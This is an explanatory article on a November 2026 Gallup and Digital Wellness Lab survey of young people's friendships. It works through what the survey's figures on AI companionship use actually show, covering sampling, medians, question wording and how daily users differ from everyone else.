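# Who relies on AI for companionship in the November 2026 Gallup report on Gen Z friendship

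## What is the report, and whom did it survey?

On 17 November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, published a survey of friendship, online life and wellbeing among 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Most of its questions are about friends, family and phones. A smaller set covers how often young people use artificial intelligence (AI) and for what purposes, including companionship. Thirty-three percent of respondents had used AI for companionship.

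Chatbots became a possible source of company almost as a by-product. A program that drafts essays will also reply to a message about a bad day, and several companies sell apps that present the chatbot as a friend or partner. A survey can estimate how many people turn to chatbots for company and who they are. How reliable those estimates are depends on who the respondents were and how the pollsters reached them.

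*Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), an article in the Russian online newspaper Век, gives the report's title in Russian. It translates roughly as "Friendship in an online and offline world", with a subtitle about young people's digital lives, connections and wellbeing. Gallup also published its own article (number 716486 in its poll series) with the report, and much of the press coverage links to that article.

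### Authors and funding

The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the study, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a staff report from Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site in New York State. The fund belongs to the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Pinterest's *Powered by partnership* (2026) says the fund backs people and organisations that help the young "feel supported, connected and hopeful in a digital age". The title of Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, also includes Pinterest's name.

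Pinterest, the funder, runs a platform whose users include young people, and it had been a partner of the Lab since at least 2023. Its *The Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023) announced the company's support for a call to action for technology firms, which the Lab had created with Pinterest.

Pinterest's funding matters most where the study compares online habits with one another or with life at home. The study found that family circumstances are more closely associated with wellbeing than online habits are, and that scrolling through short videos was the only online activity negatively associated with how people rate their lives. Neither result reflects badly on Pinterest, a platform built on still images. That isn't evidence that anyone skewed the analysis, and Pinterest has no obvious stake in whether 33% or 23% of young people use AI for companionship. Still, a reader who cites the study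 on screens and wellbeing should mention the funder.

In July and August 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 1,598 Americans aged 13 to 17 about belonging, social support and online connection. The 2026 survey reached ten times as many people, included young adults and extended well beyond the United States.

### What the survey measured

The researchers distinguished three kinds of friendship, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026): those in which people meet face to face, those that began in person and now run mostly online, and those that exist only online. An *in-person friend* is a close friend of the first kind, and an *online-only friend* is a close friend of the third. Respondents rated how much support and closeness these friendships gave them, and the researchers sorted the ratings into low, medium and high quality.

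The researchers also measured respondents' well-being. Respondents rated their lives on a ten-point scale, a measure pollsters call a life evaluation, and answered questions about loneliness. They also completed a screening questionnaire on symptoms of anxiety and depression, which is not a clinical diagnosis, as Fingerlakes1.com notes.

Other questions covered watching short and long videos online, talking to others, looking things up, buying and selling, and posting one's own content. The researchers built an index of *digital attachment* from answers to three more questions, about time spent on the most-used platform, going online in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone. They also asked about home and neighbourhood, including whether the family has enough money, whether respondents feel safe at home and when walking alone after dark, how good their relationship with a parent or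 other main caregiver is, and whether they trust any adult outside the family.

The long list lets researchers account for, or "adjust for", other factors. For example, if people with few friends rate their lives lower and also tend to come from poorer homes, a researcher can compare people from similarly comfortable homes and see how much of the gap remains. The largest adjusted gap in the study concerns home life. Young people who felt financially comfortable, always felt safe at home and had a good relationship with their caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on average, than those with the opposite experience on all three counts. That compares two extremes, and Век warns against expecting the same gain from improving any one of the three.

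Adjustment can account only for what the survey asked about, and it cannot show which of two linked things came first. The adjusted result is still an *association*, a statistical link between two answers, and the researchers present their findings that way.

### How many have close friends

In the median country, 93% of respondents had an in-person friend and 37% had an online-only friend. Respondents were also more likely to rate their in-person friendship as high quality (41%) than their online-only friendship (26%).

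Each percentage has a *base*, the group of respondents it describes. The base of the 26% is the 37% of young people who have an online-only friend, so about one young person in ten has an online-only friendship that they rate as high quality. The wording in the two articles leaves unclear whether the 41% describes everyone or only those with an in-person friend. Since 93% have such a friend, the choice of base changes the result by about three points.

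Around 93% of respondents had a close friend whom they meet in person, but well under half gave the friendship the top rating. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media, therefore overstates the finding when it reports that around 93% had "at least one strong in-person friendship". The difference matters to any argument about AI because a young person can belong to the 93% and still lack someone to confide in.

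"Online-only" describes the friend, and most participants with such a friend also had friends they met in person. While 37% of participants had an online-only friend, only 4% had close digital relationships and no in-person friend, so about nine in ten of those with an online-only friend also had one they met face to face. Among those with close online friends, 68% wanted to spend more time with friends in real life.

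In-person friendship also has a stronger link to wellbeing than online-only friendship. Respondents with a good in-person friendship had about twice the odds of being in the group doing best as those without one. Having an online-only friend was not linked to a comparable advantage once the researchers had accounted for other kinds of friendship.

### What a median across countries means

The 93% and the 37% are medians across countries. Each is the point halfway between the eighth and ninth values when the 16 countries' percentages are put in order.

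If 20%, 25%, 33%, 45% and 70% of young people in five hypothetical countries did something, the median would be 33%. The average would be 38.6%, because the country at 70% raises it. If that country's figure fell to 50%, the average would drop to 34.6% but the median would stay the same. One country with unusual results or bad fieldwork therefore has little effect on the median.

The median counts each country once, even though the United States has roughly nine times as many people as Poland. The share of all young people in the 16 countries who have an online-only friend could therefore be higher or lower than the 37% median, depending on the figures in the most populous countries. The median also doesn't show how much the countries differ. It could be 37% if all 16 countries fell between 35% and 39%, or if they ranged from 15% to 60%.

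Medians also can't be combined exactly, because the country in the middle for in-person friends may be near the top for online-only friends. Calculations such as "a quarter of 37%" therefore give only an order of magnitude. In press accounts, Век calls the 93% median an average across countries, and Gault treats it as a share of the young people surveyed. The error probably matters little at 93%, because no country can be far above that figure, but it could matter more for a behaviour that varies widely between countries.

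### The sample

Fieldwork ran from 28 May to 21 August 2026. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the same dates, ages and sample size as the other detailed accounts. Press coverage names 11 of the 16 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Gault slightly overstates the sample as "more than 16,000", when it was 15,925. The article also says that the study used online surveys, but this was true in only 14 of the 16 countries. In the other two, interviewers questioned people face to face. Fingerlakes1.com reports this split but doesn't name the two countries.

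Besides the presence of an interviewer, the two methods differ in how they select people. The face-to-face samples were *probability samples*, in which the pollster selects at random from something close to a full list of the population, often a map of districts and households. Every eligible person has some chance of selection, and the pollster knows that chance. The online samples were *nonprobability samples*, in which people's chances of selection are unknown. Such samples usually come from an online panel, a pool of volunteers who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for small rewards. People who have never heard of the panel have no chance of taking part, and nobody knows how likely everyone else was to join.

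Pollsters have two standard ways to correct an unrepresentative sample. They can set quotas, for instance by closing the survey to young women once enough of them have answered. They can also weight the answers afterwards, so that a respondent from an underrepresented group counts for more than one person. Both methods match the sample to the population on the traits the pollster has chosen, usually age, sex, region and perhaps education, but they do little to correct for other traits.

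### How precise are the figures?

News reports often give a poll's margin of error, the range within which the true figure probably lies. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the percentage found, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people who answered. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure.

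If the 15,925 respondents were divided evenly, each country would have about 995. For a result of 33% in one country, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 995), or 2.9 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 30% and 36%. The margin for the difference between two such countries would be about 4 points, because both results are uncertain. Countries at 35% and 32% could easily have the same true figure.

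The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. If a fifth of a country's respondents use AI every day, that group has about 200 people. A result of 50% among them has a margin of 6.9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 43% to 57%. A gap between two groups of 200 would have to reach almost 10 points before it clearly exceeded chance. Margins of about this size apply to any claim about daily users within a single country, even though the survey has nearly 16,000 respondents in total.

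Strictly speaking, these margins do not apply to the 14 online samples. The formula measures only the error from random sampling, and the people in these samples volunteered to join a panel. Those who join may differ from those who do not, and a bigger sample does not reduce any error this causes.

A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that a quarter of a country's young people spend most of their free time online, and that 40% of them have used AI for companionship, compared with 20% of everyone else. The true national figure is 25%. If these heavy internet users are more willing to join survey panels and make up 60% of the sample, the survey's estimate will be 32%. The estimate will be the same with 1,000 respondents or 100,000, but the formula will give a smaller margin of error for the larger sample. Weighting by age and sex will not correct the error, because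 heavy internet users come in every age and both sexes.

No published figure shows that this happened in the Gallup survey, but the risk is more serious here than in a poll about, say, food. The survey set out to count online-only friends and AI use, and people who answer online questionnaires for small rewards are plausibly more comfortable online than their peers. That is why my example shows an overestimate, which seems the likelier error.

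The face-to-face samples don't have this problem, but they have smaller ones. Interviewers usually visit clusters of neighbouring households to save travel. Because neighbours resemble each other, each interview adds less information, and the true margin of error is wider than the simple formula suggests. People also tend to admit less to a stranger in the room than to a screen, which matters for questions about loneliness or confiding in a chatbot. If results from the two face-to-face countries differ from the rest, the cause may be the country or the presence of an interviewer, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

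Comparisons between groups in one country's sample are more reliable than the percentages for each group. If a panel contains too many heavy internet users, the percentages for young men and young women will probably both be too high, but the gap between them may still be about right. That is a reasonable assumption, though it fails when the panel attracts unusual young men but typical young women.

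The season may also have affected answers about recent habits, though it should hardly change whether someone reports having a close friend. Most schools in Europe and North America are closed from late June to late August, which changes how much time teenagers spend with classmates and how much they spend alone with a phone. In Brazil and Australia, those weeks fall in winter, mostly during term.

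### What the sample can say about Gen Z

Headlines often replace "young people" with "Gen Z", a label that usually covers a wider range of ages than the survey's 15 to 22. The World Happiness Report (2026), for example, counts everyone born in or after 1997, which makes the oldest members 29 in 2026. People who were 15 to 22 during the fieldwork were born between 2003 and 2011, so the survey leaves out everyone aged 23 to 29 and children under 15.

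The survey left out older members of Gen Z, whose lives tend to differ from those of the 15- to 22-year-olds it covered. Most people between 15 and 22 are at school, at university or in a first job, and many live with their parents, so questions about caregivers and safety at home make sense for them. By their late twenties, more have moved out, found steady work or settled with a partner. Friendships change with these circumstances, and the reasons for turning to a chatbot may change too. A result for 15- to 22-year-olds could therefore be too high or too low for Gen Z as a whole, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

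The finding is also limited to the countries surveyed. Of the eleven that the coverage names, only Brazil is outside the World Bank's high-income group, and none is in Africa or South Asia, where a large share of the world's young people live. The correct description is "a third of the 15- to 22-year-olds surveyed in 16 countries," because "a third of Gen Z" would include older members of the generation and people in countries that the survey didn't cover.

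Within those limits, the survey asked people of the same ages the same questions in many countries during the same three months, which a national poll cannot do. Each person answered only once, so the survey does not show how respondents came to have the friends and habits they reported. The next phase of the project will look more closely at young people's experiences, and Век reports that the results should appear in early 2027.

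## How did the survey ask about AI companionship?

News articles paraphrase the survey's question about AI companionship in different ways instead of quoting it. *Generación Z e inteligencia artificial* (Parolari, 2026), published in the Spanish-language edition of the technology site Gizmodo, gives the most detailed paraphrase. It describes the 33% as young people who had "alguna vez" (ever) turned to AI for social company, and later as those who had used it as a "compañero social o amigo" (social companion or friend). Gault writes that they used AI "as a companion", and Antipov writes that they used it for friendly conversation. The full report, which the Lab has posted on its website as a PDF, is a better source for quoting the question.

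The differences between these paraphrases could change people's answers. A student who jokes with a chatbot for ten minutes might well say no when asked about using AI as a friend. If respondents saw the words "social companion or friend", the 33% probably leaves out a good deal of casual chat, more than it would if they saw only "companionship".

None of these articles mentions a definition of companionship for respondents. Without one, each person decides what counts. Some will think only of apps that act as a friend or partner, while others will include any chat they started because nobody else was around. Pollsters can narrow the meaning by adding a reason. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University report on American adults, lists "for companionship when they feel lonely" among people's purposes. Someone who chats with a bot out of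 boredom could say no to that and yes to plain "companionship".

Translation could also explain some of the gap between two countries. The countries named in the previous section have at least eight main languages between them, and respondents presumably answered in their own. Many languages have no exact equivalent for "companionship." The Spanish article used words for company or a friend, and the Russian article used words for friendly conversation. The questionnaire's translators may have made similarly different choices.

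### Answer options and time frame

The survey found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% to ask for advice and 33% for companionship. These figures add up to 183%, so respondents could report more than one use. They may have ticked every use that applied on a list, or answered yes or no to each one. A list would probably give a lower figure for companionship, because people tend to hurry through lists and leave out items they would have said yes to if asked directly.

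The researchers may also have used a frequency scale, as they did for online activities. Век reports, for example, that 72% of respondents watched short videos often or very often. If the AI questions had similar options, the 33% could combine everyone who chose anything above "never", and the researchers would know how many used AI for companionship often and how many rarely did.

Of the three journalists, only Parolari gives a time frame, which is "ever". ChatGPT, which brought chatbots to a mass audience, came out in November 2022, about three and a half years before the fieldwork began. Someone who tried a chatbot for company once in 2023 and disliked it would therefore count, as would someone who used one the night before the survey.

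The question about general AI use covered a shorter period. The researchers, quoted by Gault, write that nearly half of young people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had used AI "no more than a few times in the past month". Any comparison of companionship use between daily AI users and others therefore combines a recent habit with something that may have happened years ago. In the median country, half of daily AI users had used AI for companionship at least once, but not necessarily every day. That half would include a student who uses a chatbot for homework every day and once told it about a breakup.

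### Are the three figures medians, and of whom?

Parolari states that the 33% is a median across the 16 countries, so the share of all respondents may differ somewhat. Gault and Antipov give the 82% and 68% alongside the 33% and treat all three as shares of respondents. The 82% and 68% are probably medians too, since the researchers used medians to summarise their results on friendship.

It is harder to tell whether the base includes people who never use AI. Parolari describes the 33% as a share of the young people surveyed, which would include them, but this is weak evidence because journalists often drop phrases such as "among those who use AI". The researchers' figure for infrequent AI use in the three English-speaking countries is better evidence because they note that it includes people "who have not used it at all". They evidently kept non-users in the base for that question, and the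 simplest assumption is that they did the same for the figures on how people use AI.

If the 33% is a share of all young people, it includes those who have never used AI in the base, and the percentage among AI users is higher. In a country with exactly the three published figures, at least 82% of young people have used AI for something, so the 33% would be at most 40% of AI users. If the 33% is instead a share of AI users, it would be about 30% of all young people, with one in ten never having used AI. The uncertainty about the base changes the result by a few points, so "about a third" is still a fair description.

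The published figures also don't show how far the three uses overlap. In the same country, 82% of young people used AI for information and 33% for companionship, which adds up to 115%, so at least 15% used it for both. The overlap between advice and companionship could be anywhere from 1% to 33%, so nearly everyone who used AI for companionship may also have asked it for advice, or hardly anyone may have.

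The overlap is probably large, because one conversation can serve both purposes. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend wants advice, but may stay for half an hour because it is pleasant to have someone to tell. The teenager may report advice, companionship or both, depending on how they think of the conversation afterwards. The Lab's earlier *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), which covered teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States, drew similar distinctions.

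### Use, companions, friends and reliance

Writers describe the same 33% in ways that imply different things. "Used AI for companionship" is true of anyone who has done so once. "Has an AI companion" suggests an ongoing relationship, usually with a particular chatbot or character. "Has an AI friend" also suggests that the person feels affection for it, or at least believes the relationship resembles a friendship. "Relies on AI for companionship" implies that the person would be lonelier or worse off without it, perhaps because they have few other people to turn to.

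Three imaginary respondents might all truthfully say they have used AI for companionship, despite using it in very different ways. One chatted with a bot for twenty minutes last year while bored on a train. Another talks about the day every night with the same general-purpose assistant that helps with schoolwork. The third has a companionship app with a named character and opens it on some weekends.

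| Respondent | Used AI for companionship | Has an AI companion | Has an AI friend | Relies on AI for companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted once when bored | Yes | No | No | No |
| Talks nightly to a general assistant | Yes | Arguably | Depends on how they see it | Quite possibly |
| Uses a companion app on some weekends | Yes | Yes | Depends on how they see it | Probably not |

Of the three, the nightly talker is the most likely to rely on AI, yet uses no product that anyone would call a companion. The app user has a companion app but could probably give it up without much trouble. Counting people who have companion apps would therefore be a poor way to find those who depend on a chatbot. The survey's broader question has the advantage of including people who confide in an ordinary assistant.

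The question clearly supports only the first of the four descriptions. "Has an AI friend" comes closer to being supported if respondents saw the word "friend". But having once used something as a friend is different from having a friend, just as a person can confide in a taxi driver for one journey without the two becoming friends.

Anyone who relies on AI for companionship has also used it for companionship, so if people answered candidly, the share who rely on it is no higher than 33% in the median country. The true share could exceed 33% if embarrassment makes people who depend on a chatbot less willing to admit it than people who tried it for fun, or if the question's wording leads some heavy users to count their nightly conversations as advice instead of companionship.

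Figures for the United States suggest that the true share is well below the ceiling. There, 26% had used AI for companionship, but only 20% used AI at least once a day for any purpose, so at least 6 of the 26 points must come from less frequent users. If half of daily users had used it for companionship, as in the median country, they would make up 10 points and less frequent users the other 16. On that estimate, most young Americans who have used AI for companionship don't use AI every day for any purpose. Some may still rely on it, but it is unusual to rely on something used only twice a week.

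### Where does "rely" come from?

In the quotes that appear in the press, the researchers use milder language than "rely". They refer to "AI companionship" and ask whether young people "turn to AI because they feel lonely". Gallup's launch page describes the subject as "emerging AI companionship". Gault, Antipov and Parolari don't apply "rely" to the 33% either. The word looks more like a later paraphrase than a term from the study, although only the full report could confirm that.

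The same articles show how a claim can grow stronger as people retell it. Parolari writes that the young people turned to AI at some time in their lives, but the headline describes one in three as "already" using it as a friend, which turns a past experience into a present habit. Antipov's opening sentence makes the same change. Gault first reports that 33% "said they had an AI companion" and several paragraphs later that 33% "used it as a companion". The later wording is safer to repeat. "Has a companion" can easily become "relies on a companion", and a reader who sees only that last version can't know that the question might have counted a single chat.

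### What would follow-up questions add?

The survey asked at least one follow-up question, in which respondents rated the quality of their AI companionship as high, medium or low. This measured what people think of the experience, but not how often they have it or whether they need it. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have no one else could give it a low rating and still keep using it. The researchers advise caution in comparing these ratings with those for human friendships, because people may expect different things from a chatbot and a friend.

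None of the articles reports a question about how often respondents used AI for companionship. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025) asked respondents how often in the past month they had felt that they belonged to a community, with five options from "never" to "every day". The same scale, applied to talking to AI for company, would distinguish one-off chats from daily use.

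Asking how often people use AI for companionship could change what the result means. Suppose 33% of young people in each of two countries have done it, so the survey's headline figure is the same for both. In the first country, 30 of those 33 percentage points come from people who did it once or twice, and in the second, 30 come from people who do it every day. Many young people in the first country are curious about chatbots, while many in the second have a habit that parents and doctors would want to understand.

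Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean dependence, since some people talk to a chatbot daily as a pastime and wouldn't much mind if it disappeared. To measure dependence, a pollster has to ask whether people would be upset to lose the chatbot, have tried and failed to cut down, or have anyone else to talk to about the same things. The Gallup survey included a question of this kind about phones, since its index of digital attachment includes feeling lost without one. A similar question about chatbots would have come much closer to measuring reliance.

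A survey can also ask what people let a chatbot influence. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that 67% of American adults who use AI companions had used them for health and lifestyle advice, and 41% for financial advice. This measures reliance on a chatbot's judgement rather than on its company. Someone who consults a chatbot about a loan may feel nothing for it, and the measure would leave out anyone who finds it comforting every evening but never takes its advice.

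## Which groups use AI for companionship most?

Daily AI users are far more likely than other young people to have used AI for companionship. In the median country, half of daily users had done so, compared with 33% of all respondents. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely than others to have done so, although neither Gault nor Antipov gives a percentage for them. In the United States, 26% of all respondents had used AI for companionship, seven points below the median.

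Век also says that 42% of respondents with very high digital attachment reported marked loneliness, but this is not a result about AI.

### Daily AI users compared with everyone else

The national rate of 33% includes daily users, so comparing it with their 50% understates how much they differ from other young people. If 20% of young people use AI every day, then 200 of every 1,000 are daily users, and 100 of them have used it for companionship. At the national rate, 330 of the 1,000 have done so, which leaves 230 among the 800 who use AI less often or not at all, a rate of 29%.

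If d is the share of young people who use AI daily, written as a fraction, the calculation is

rate among everyone else (%) = (33 − 50 × d) / (1 − d)

In the countries that Gault names, daily use runs from about 20% to almost 40%. The table applies the formula across that range.

| Share who use AI daily | Companionship use among everyone else | Gap between daily users and everyone else | Daily users as a share of all companionship users |
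|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 21 points | 30% |
| 35% | 24% | 26 points | 53% |
| 40% | 22% | 28 points | 61% |

Daily users are roughly twice as likely as everyone else to have used AI for companionship. Where daily use is common, they make up most of the people who have done so, but elsewhere they don't, because less frequent users far outnumber them.

Some of the gap is automatic, because "everyone else" includes people who have never used AI and so can't have used it for company. Based on the published figures, at most 18% of young people have never used it. Without them, the rate among occasional users could be as high as 37% if a fifth of young people use AI daily, or 31% if two-fifths do. The gap between daily and occasional users could then be as small as 13 points in the first case and 19 in the second.

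The 33% is probably a share of all young people. If it is instead a share of AI users, the rate among everyone else falls to between 17% and 25%.

The formula works exactly within one country but only approximately for medians, as the three invented countries below show.

| | Share who use AI daily | Companionship use among daily users | Companionship use among everyone else | Companionship use overall |
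|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 70% | 30% | 38% |
| Country B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Country C | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| Median | 30% | 50% | 30% | 33% |

The formula gives 26% for everyone else when it uses the medians for daily use, daily users and the whole population, but the true median is 30%. A four-point error wouldn't change the conclusion that daily users report much more companionship use, but it is a reason not to quote "22%" or "29%" as a survey finding.

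Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 200 daily users and 800 other respondents in one country, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points if the sample were random, well below the gap of 20 points or more.

### Why daily users are likelier to have tried it

People who use AI every day have had more chances to try any particular use of it. Imagine that everyone has the same 1-in-500 chance of chatting for company on a day when they open a chatbot. The probability of having done so at least once after n days of use is

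1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

After a year, this comes to about 52% for someone who uses AI every day and 10% for someone who uses it once a week, even though the daily user in this example has no stronger desire for a chatbot's company than the weekly user.

The survey's gap is smaller than the one in this example, probably because people vary in how interested they are in using a chatbot for company. Some will try it in their first week with a chatbot, while others never will, even if they often use one for homework.

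Half of daily users may have used AI for companionship at some point even if nearly all their messages are about other things, such as essays and recipes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance.

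One way to find out whether companionship is special is to check for the same gap in other uses of AI. If daily users are also twice as likely to have made a picture with AI, for example, then their higher companionship rate mostly reflects how much they use AI in general. Looking up information would be a poor comparison because 82% of young people have done it, which leaves too little room for daily users' rate to be twice as high.

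The link can also run the other way, because a young person who talks to a chatbot for companionship every evening is a daily user for that reason alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 young people, 100 of the 200 daily users had at some time used AI for companionship. If 40 of those 100 use AI every day only because of their evening chats, without the chats there would be 160 daily users, of whom 60 (38%) had used it for companionship. Adding the other 40 to everyone else would raise that group's rate to 32%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to about 5. The figure of 40 is invented, but the example shows that a fairly small number of devoted users could account for much of the gap.

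If daily users turn to AI for companionship simply because they have more opportunities to do so, companionship use will probably rise as AI becomes a more ordinary part of school and work, even if young people don't become more isolated. If a wish for company brings people back every day, the daily users include many of those whom parents and doctors would most want to know about. Asking what people mainly use AI for on a typical day would help to separate these explanations.

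American adults show a similar pattern. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 66% of daily AI users were "AI companion users", and that the share was highest among frequent AI users and people aged 18 to 49. This label is much broader than companionship in the Gallup survey. It includes anyone who has used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, such as amusing themselves or asking for relationship advice. The 66% therefore can't be compared with Gallup's 50%, but in both surveys the people who use AI most are also the most likely to have used it socially.

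### Young people with online-only friends

In the median country, 37% of respondents had an online-only friend, so this group is large enough to affect the overall rate. If 40% of them had used AI for companionship, the rate among everyone else would be about 29%. If 50% had, it would be 23%. Without the actual percentage, readers can't tell whether having an online-only friend makes as much difference as using AI every day.

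Few of the young people in this group talk to strangers and chatbots because they have nobody to meet in person, since only 4% of respondents had close digital relationships and no in-person friend.

Those 4% could still raise the group's rate somewhat. If all of them had used AI for companionship, and 30% of all other respondents had, the rate among people with online-only friends would be about 38%, 8 points above everyone else. That is close to the largest gap the 4% could produce on their own. A larger one would have to involve young people who also have friends they meet face to face.

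Having an online-only friend may also be a sign of something else that makes people more likely to try a chatbot, most obviously comfort with typing to someone they can't see. A teenager who has spent years talking to a friend from an online game already knows how to be close to someone through text, and a chatbot works similarly. Time online could matter too, since people who spend more of it will meet more new friends and see more new AI products.

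*Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship*, a Pew Research Center article (McClain, 2026), reports that roughly a quarter of Americans have friends they met online, and that younger and LGBTQ adults are especially likely to. Most people with such friends have since met them in person, so they are not the same group as Gallup's respondents with online-only friends. But the result suggests how a third factor could link online friendship and AI companionship without either one leading to the other. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may look for friends online because there are few people nearby to confide in, and may try a chatbot for the same reason.

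### Does AI replace people or supplement them?

In a passage that Gault quotes, the researchers write that the patterns "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships". That is, the patterns do not show whether time with a chatbot adds to time with people or replaces some of it.

A survey that questions each person once can't show whether AI companionship replaces contact with friends or adds to it. Two 17-year-olds might each have one online-only friend and one in-person friend, and both might have used AI for companionship. One used to phone the in-person friend most evenings and now talks to a chatbot instead. The other sees both friends as often as before and talks to the chatbot late at night, when the friends are asleep. Their survey answers could be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how much time each spent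 with friends before using the chatbot.

Other results in the survey only indirectly suggest whether AI supplements friendship or substitutes for it. Most young people with close online friends wanted more time with friends in real life, so they haven't lost interest in meeting people. They could still be using AI either to supplement their friendships or as a substitute for lack of anything better. A teenager whose friends live far away may talk to a chatbot every day and still want to see them in person. Antipov adds that specialists have not yet found convincing evidence that AI friendship in itself destroys real social ties.

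Researchers can learn more from an experiment, because they change how much people use AI and then record what else changes. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the longer break. The two-week group met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

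That is good evidence that AI can replace some human contact, but the contact was mostly practical. In the experiment, 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a maths problem no longer has to ask a classmate, and the two students miss the conversation that might have followed. Chatting to a bot for company could have the same effect, a stronger one or none at all. Finding out would require an experiment that takes away only the companionship use, or one that recruits people who mainly use AI for company.

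For anyone worried about young people seeing less of each other, asking AI for advice may matter more than using it for companionship. The 68% who have asked it for advice may include more people who would otherwise have gone to a friend or parent than the 33% who have used it for companionship.

### Age, gender and young people without close friends

Gault, Antipov and Век report no companionship rates by age or gender. They must have recorded both, because they adjusted for them elsewhere in the analysis, along with country, the quality of the relationship with a parent or caregiver, and whether respondents live in a city or the countryside.

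The missing age figures matter because 15 to 22 covers very different stages of life. If every year of age were equally common in the sample, the overall figure of 33% could mean that 28% of those aged 15 to 17 and 36% of those aged 18 to 22 had used AI for companionship, or that 41% of the younger group and 28% of the older one had. A school deciding what to tell its pupils would want to know which is closer to the truth. Elon University's finding about adults aged 18 to 49 doesn't help because it combines 18- to 22-year-olds with much older adults.

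An overall rate of 33% also doesn't show whether use differs by gender. The rate could be 38% among young men and 28% among young women, the reverse, or the same for both. News stories about AI companions often feature a lonely young man with a virtual girlfriend, but the survey results reported in the press neither support nor contradict that picture.

A companionship rate would also be valuable for young people without any close friends. When the researchers looked at who has none of the three kinds of friendship in the survey, having no trusted adult outside the family stood out, and the association remained substantial after they adjusted for the other factors. A young person in that position may have no friend, teacher, coach or neighbour to confide in, and would seem to have the most reason to turn to a chatbot.

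Even if the researchers had asked every young person without a close friend about AI, the result for a single country would be too imprecise to be useful. In the median country, 7% of respondents had no in-person friend and 4% had only digital friendships, which leaves roughly 3% with no close friend of any kind, or about 30 people in a sample of 995. If a third of them had used AI for companionship, the margin of error would be about 17 points. Combining all 16 countries would give a group of nearly 500 and reduce the margin to about 4 points, which is precise enough for a useful international figure.

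### Daily AI use by country

About 20% of young people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada used AI at least once a day, according to Gault. The figure was around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil.

A separate survey supports the American figure. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 22% of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI daily and another 29% used it weekly. The remaining 49% or so used it less than weekly or never, which is close to the "nearly half" of young people in the three English-speaking countries who had used it no more than a few times in the past month. The surveys cover different age ranges, so the figures need not match exactly.

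Gault describes the low figures as a lack of interest in AI. They could also reflect school bans, doubts about its accuracy, or a preference for doing things without it. The figures measure how often people use AI, and a person may be very interested in something they rarely use.

Brazil's share of daily AI users is twice that of the United States, but its companionship rate need not be twice as high. In a country in the middle, it is plausible that 50% of daily users and 26% of everyone else have used AI for companionship. If those figures held in every country, the rate would be about 31% where a fifth of young people use AI daily and 36% where two-fifths do. Doubling daily use would add only 5 points, because many occasional users have also tried AI for companionship.

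The actual American rate, 26%, is about 5 points lower than this calculation predicts, which is more than the margin of error of about 3 points for a random sample of 995. Infrequent AI use explains some of the gap between the United States and the median country, but young Americans also seem less likely to have used AI for companionship than their overall AI use would suggest. Possible reasons include distrust of AI, how respondents understood the question, and the make-up of the American panel.

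For the same reason, a ranking of countries by daily AI use is not a ranking by companionship use. Gault and Antipov give no companionship rates for Brazil, Japan or Italy. Brazil probably has more companionship users than the United States, since many more young Brazilians use AI every day. But that is a guess based on daily use, and a country where young people use AI mainly for schoolwork could have many daily users and few who use it for companionship.

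### How users rate AI companionship

In Australia, almost half of those who had used AI for companionship rated it high quality, while in Poland only 12% did. In most countries, medium was the most common of the three ratings.

Antipov describes the Polish figure as the share who gave a "positive" rating. The other 88% gave a medium or low rating. Antipov's wording makes them sound unhappy, but many may have found the experience pleasant. People who chatted with a bot a few times, enjoyed it well enough and then stopped would probably give it a medium rating.

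These percentages cover only young Australians and Poles who had used AI for companionship. If a third of young people in each country had done so, about 16% of all young Australians and 4% of all young Poles would have used AI for companionship and rated it highly. Each national sample would then include about 330 companionship users, and the margin of error on the difference between the two countries would be around 6 points. The actual gap is more than 30 points, so the two groups clearly answered the question differently, though it is harder to find out why.

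The ratings may differ because different kinds of people tried AI companionship in each country. If 20% of young people in one country have used it and half of them rate it highly, while 50% in another have used it and a fifth of them rate it highly, then 10% of all young people in each country have had what they consider a high-quality experience. Users in the second country look less enthusiastic only because many more people there tried it, including those who were never likely to care for it. Comparing Australia with Poland therefore requires knowing what share of young people in each country had used AI for companionship.

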